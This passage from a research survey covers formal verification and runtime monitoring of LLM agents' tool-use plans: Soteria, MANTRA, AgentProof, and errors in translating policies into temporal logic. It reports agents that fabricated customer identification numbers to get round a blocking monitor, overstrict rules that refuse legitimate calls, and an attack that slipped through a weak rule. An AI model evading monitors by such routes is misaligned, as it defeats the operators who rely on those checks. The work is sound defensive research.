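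Both language models did better when they judged the plan without a model checker. Ramani and colleagues argue that such judgments carry no formal guarantee. However, a model checker's guarantee covers only the formal model translated from the plan. They found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan, but do not report how many.

It is unclear whether these checks were bounded. The paper explains bounded model checking and gives its formula, but it reports no value of k and does not specify whether NuSMV used that mode or its BDD-based one. The mode probably made little difference, because a correctly translated plan of ten actions has one starting state and one run. A simple simulation could also determine whether the plan reaches the goal, as it could for the car with only one possible run.

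### Soteria

A plan is harder to check when the agent has to react to what its tools return. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such plans. The language model writes its plan directly in a small formal language, so nobody has to translate it from English. The plan is a guarded transition system, in which each transition can include a tool call and the agent may take a transition only if its condition, called a guard, is true.

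Soteria checks the plan before any tool runs. It works forward from the start and computes a formula for everything that can be true at each point. A transition adds its guard and the result that the tool's description promises, and where two branches meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". For the original office plan, the formula just before write_log would be

(c ∧ a ∧ s) ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬a ∧ s).

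The second half describes a file that the agent has sent without approval, so the plan fails. Soteria also keeps a log of the calls on each path, so a rule can require, for example, that the same file was approved earlier. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks whether the plan follows all the rules, meets the requirements of every tool and never gets stuck.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The language model's plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan because the airline's policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The language model receives an explanation of the failure and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes every check, the agent continues with the best one.

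A monitor also checks each call during execution, because the agent may depart from its plan. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the call if the extended record would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer, and 43 that involve files, documents and command lines. With each of four language models, the agents broke none of the formal rules. The best result for any of the comparison methods was 93 percent of tasks without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation was also higher:

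| Tasks | Best comparison method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The advantage was less certain with a weaker model. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec, which only monitors tool calls, averaged 48.0 percent, but their confidence intervals overlap.

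The monitor accounts for most of the improvement in safety. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents committed 13 rule violations with unchecked plans and 10 with checked ones. Letting them build plans from smaller verified ones raised task success, but they still committed 12 violations. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. This is unsurprising, since the monitor enforces the same formal rules used to count violations. The result does not show that those rules match the written policies.

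A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents. The researchers then compared the drafts with the policies clause by clause and added what was missing. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 98 rules in total. The researchers still found wrong or missing rules when they reviewed the results, and corrected them.

The check before execution also assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate. Soteria monitors this assumption, as some vehicles monitor theirs, and stops if a tool returns a result that its description rules out. Monitoring would not catch the approval tool that returns too early if its response looks the same as a real approval.

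### What counts as bounded model checking

Soteria uses Dafny to try to prove conditions about the whole plan, whereas a bounded model checker searches for a bad run of at most k steps. But Soteria accepts only plans without loops, so a bounded model checker could cover the same runs by unrolling the plan to its full length.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses bounded model checking to create tests for agents rather than to check an agent's plan. The system starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for buying equipment. GPT-5.4 writes two formal versions of the relevant part. One is a transition system that defines when each tool may run, and the other is a list of checks for a particular task, such as "look at the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the item".

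The SMT solver Z3 then receives a formula unrolled for up to 16 tool calls. It searches for a sequence of calls that passes all the checks but breaks the transition system's conditions for using a tool, and for a sequence that the transition system allows but only one of the checks rejects. If it finds either, the checks and the transition system disagree, and a language model proposes a correction. Anand and colleagues chose 16 because most tasks need only a few calls and the solver slows down considerably at higher bounds. They acknowledge that the method may miss disagreements in longer sequences.

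AgentProof checks the workflow around an agent. It extracts a graph of the possible steps and checks it against an automaton for each rule. Of 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent broke a rule requiring a person to approve certain steps. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

| System | What it checks | Bounded model checking? |
|---|---|---|
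| MANTRA | two formal versions of a manual against each other | yes, up to 16 calls |
| Ramani and colleagues | a translated plan | not reported |
| Soteria, before execution | a plan without loops | no, a proof about all paths |
| Soteria, during execution | the next tool call | no, a test of the calls so far |
| AgentProof | a fixed workflow | no, a search of the whole graph |

### Longer tasks

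Dantas and colleagues found that none of the 38 studies they reviewed applied model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks. The verified systems handled 5 to 30 actions, while fixing a fault in a large software project may take hundreds. They attribute this limit to the number of states, which grows as plans get longer and involve more kinds of action.

Bounded model checking is hard to apply to many language-model agents because they choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to unroll. The number of steps alone does not explain the difficulty, since the bounded check of Compaq's processor went 144 steps deep. A monitor can still check each call as the agent makes it, but it may allow a call that leaves no permitted way to finish the task. The car that looked only three steps ahead had a similar problem.

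The survey describes an experiment in which this kind of checking worked badly. A monitor blocked up to 94 percent of two agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identification numbers. This was a single study with two fairly small language models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Soteria's success rates were much higher, which suggests that an agent does better with a plan to fall back on, although the tasks and models were different.

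The survey may have missed relevant work. Its main search ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared. When the team repeated the search in September, they found ten earlier studies that met the criteria but were not included.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

A model checker can be right about a formula that does not mean what the rule means. For the office agent, the correct formula is G(s → a): whenever the agent has sent the file, a manager has approved it. A language model might instead write

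G(s → F a),

which requires only that approval come eventually. A plan that sends the file first and asks for approval afterward satisfies this formula, so the checker would correctly report that the plan passes.

A formula can be well formed and satisfiable but still mistranslate the requirement. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, tested translations of more than 200,000 requirements for both properties. They confirmed that 86 percent of the formulas were satisfiable, but only 28 percent were equivalent to the reference formula.

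Current general-purpose models do much better, at least on short instructions. Schön and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of instructions, using a program to check whether each translation was logically equivalent to the intended formula. On commands for a mining robot, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 97.2 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 96.2 percent. On sentences with deeply nested conditions, they scored 74.0 and 73.3 percent.

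Real rules are often longer and less clear. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, gave the same texts to four translators based on language models. All four formulas had the same meaning in 86.7 percent of cases for a standard set of requirements averaging 9 words, but in only 25 percent for Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words per entry. Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid a visit to B before A, and the two readings require different formulas.

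Some errors follow a pattern. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a rule that only the person who started a call may talk, while the others may only listen. The language models often translated only one half of the rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found the opposite problem, a rule that forbids too much. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication, so the agent could never begin.

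Yu and colleagues catch many such rules by comparing them with the list of tools and their inputs. As a result, they repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a retailer. They also replay recorded conversations to check whether a rule would have blocked legitimate work. One draft rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it governed in successful conversations. But this replay checks only for rules that are too strict. In a later experiment, one attack succeeded because a rule was weaker than the policy it came from.

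Comparing independent translations can reveal both formulas that allow too much and formulas that forbid too much. Saha and colleagues turn each formula into an automaton and compute runs that one formula allows and another forbids. For the office rule, this would produce the run in which approval comes after sending. A language model then decides which runs the original text permits, and the translators revise their formulas. The method raised accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best method on benchmarks without ambiguous sentences. The driving laws had no reference formulas, but 89 of the 106 translations the team reviewed met a necessary condition for being correct.

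MANTRA's comparison of two formal versions works similarly. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 remained at the end. Anand and colleagues read every case that had passed automatically and found none in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding, though they removed a few for other reasons. This is encouraging because the same language model wrote both versions and could easily have misread the manual the same way twice.

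*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a check in which a language model translates each formal rule back into English without seeing the original sentence. The system then compares the translation with the policy. The model would translate G(s → F a) as "if the agent sends a file, approval must follow at some point", which differs visibly from the office rule. A separate step numbers every requirement in the policy to check that each has a formal counterpart. According to Yu and colleagues, the project does not report how often its checks found errors.

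Most of these systems still rely partly on people. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model drafted 45 rules covering 43 tools, and the researchers corrected them by hand and kept them fixed during the experiment. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes adding tests that a user can inspect, and warns that a proof about translated code does not cover the original program and its surroundings. Asking the user can help considerably. In one study in the survey, the share of correct temporal formulas ranged from 44.4 to 86.11 percent, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. But human reviewers also miss errors, such as those in the handwritten harnesses for C and Rust programs.
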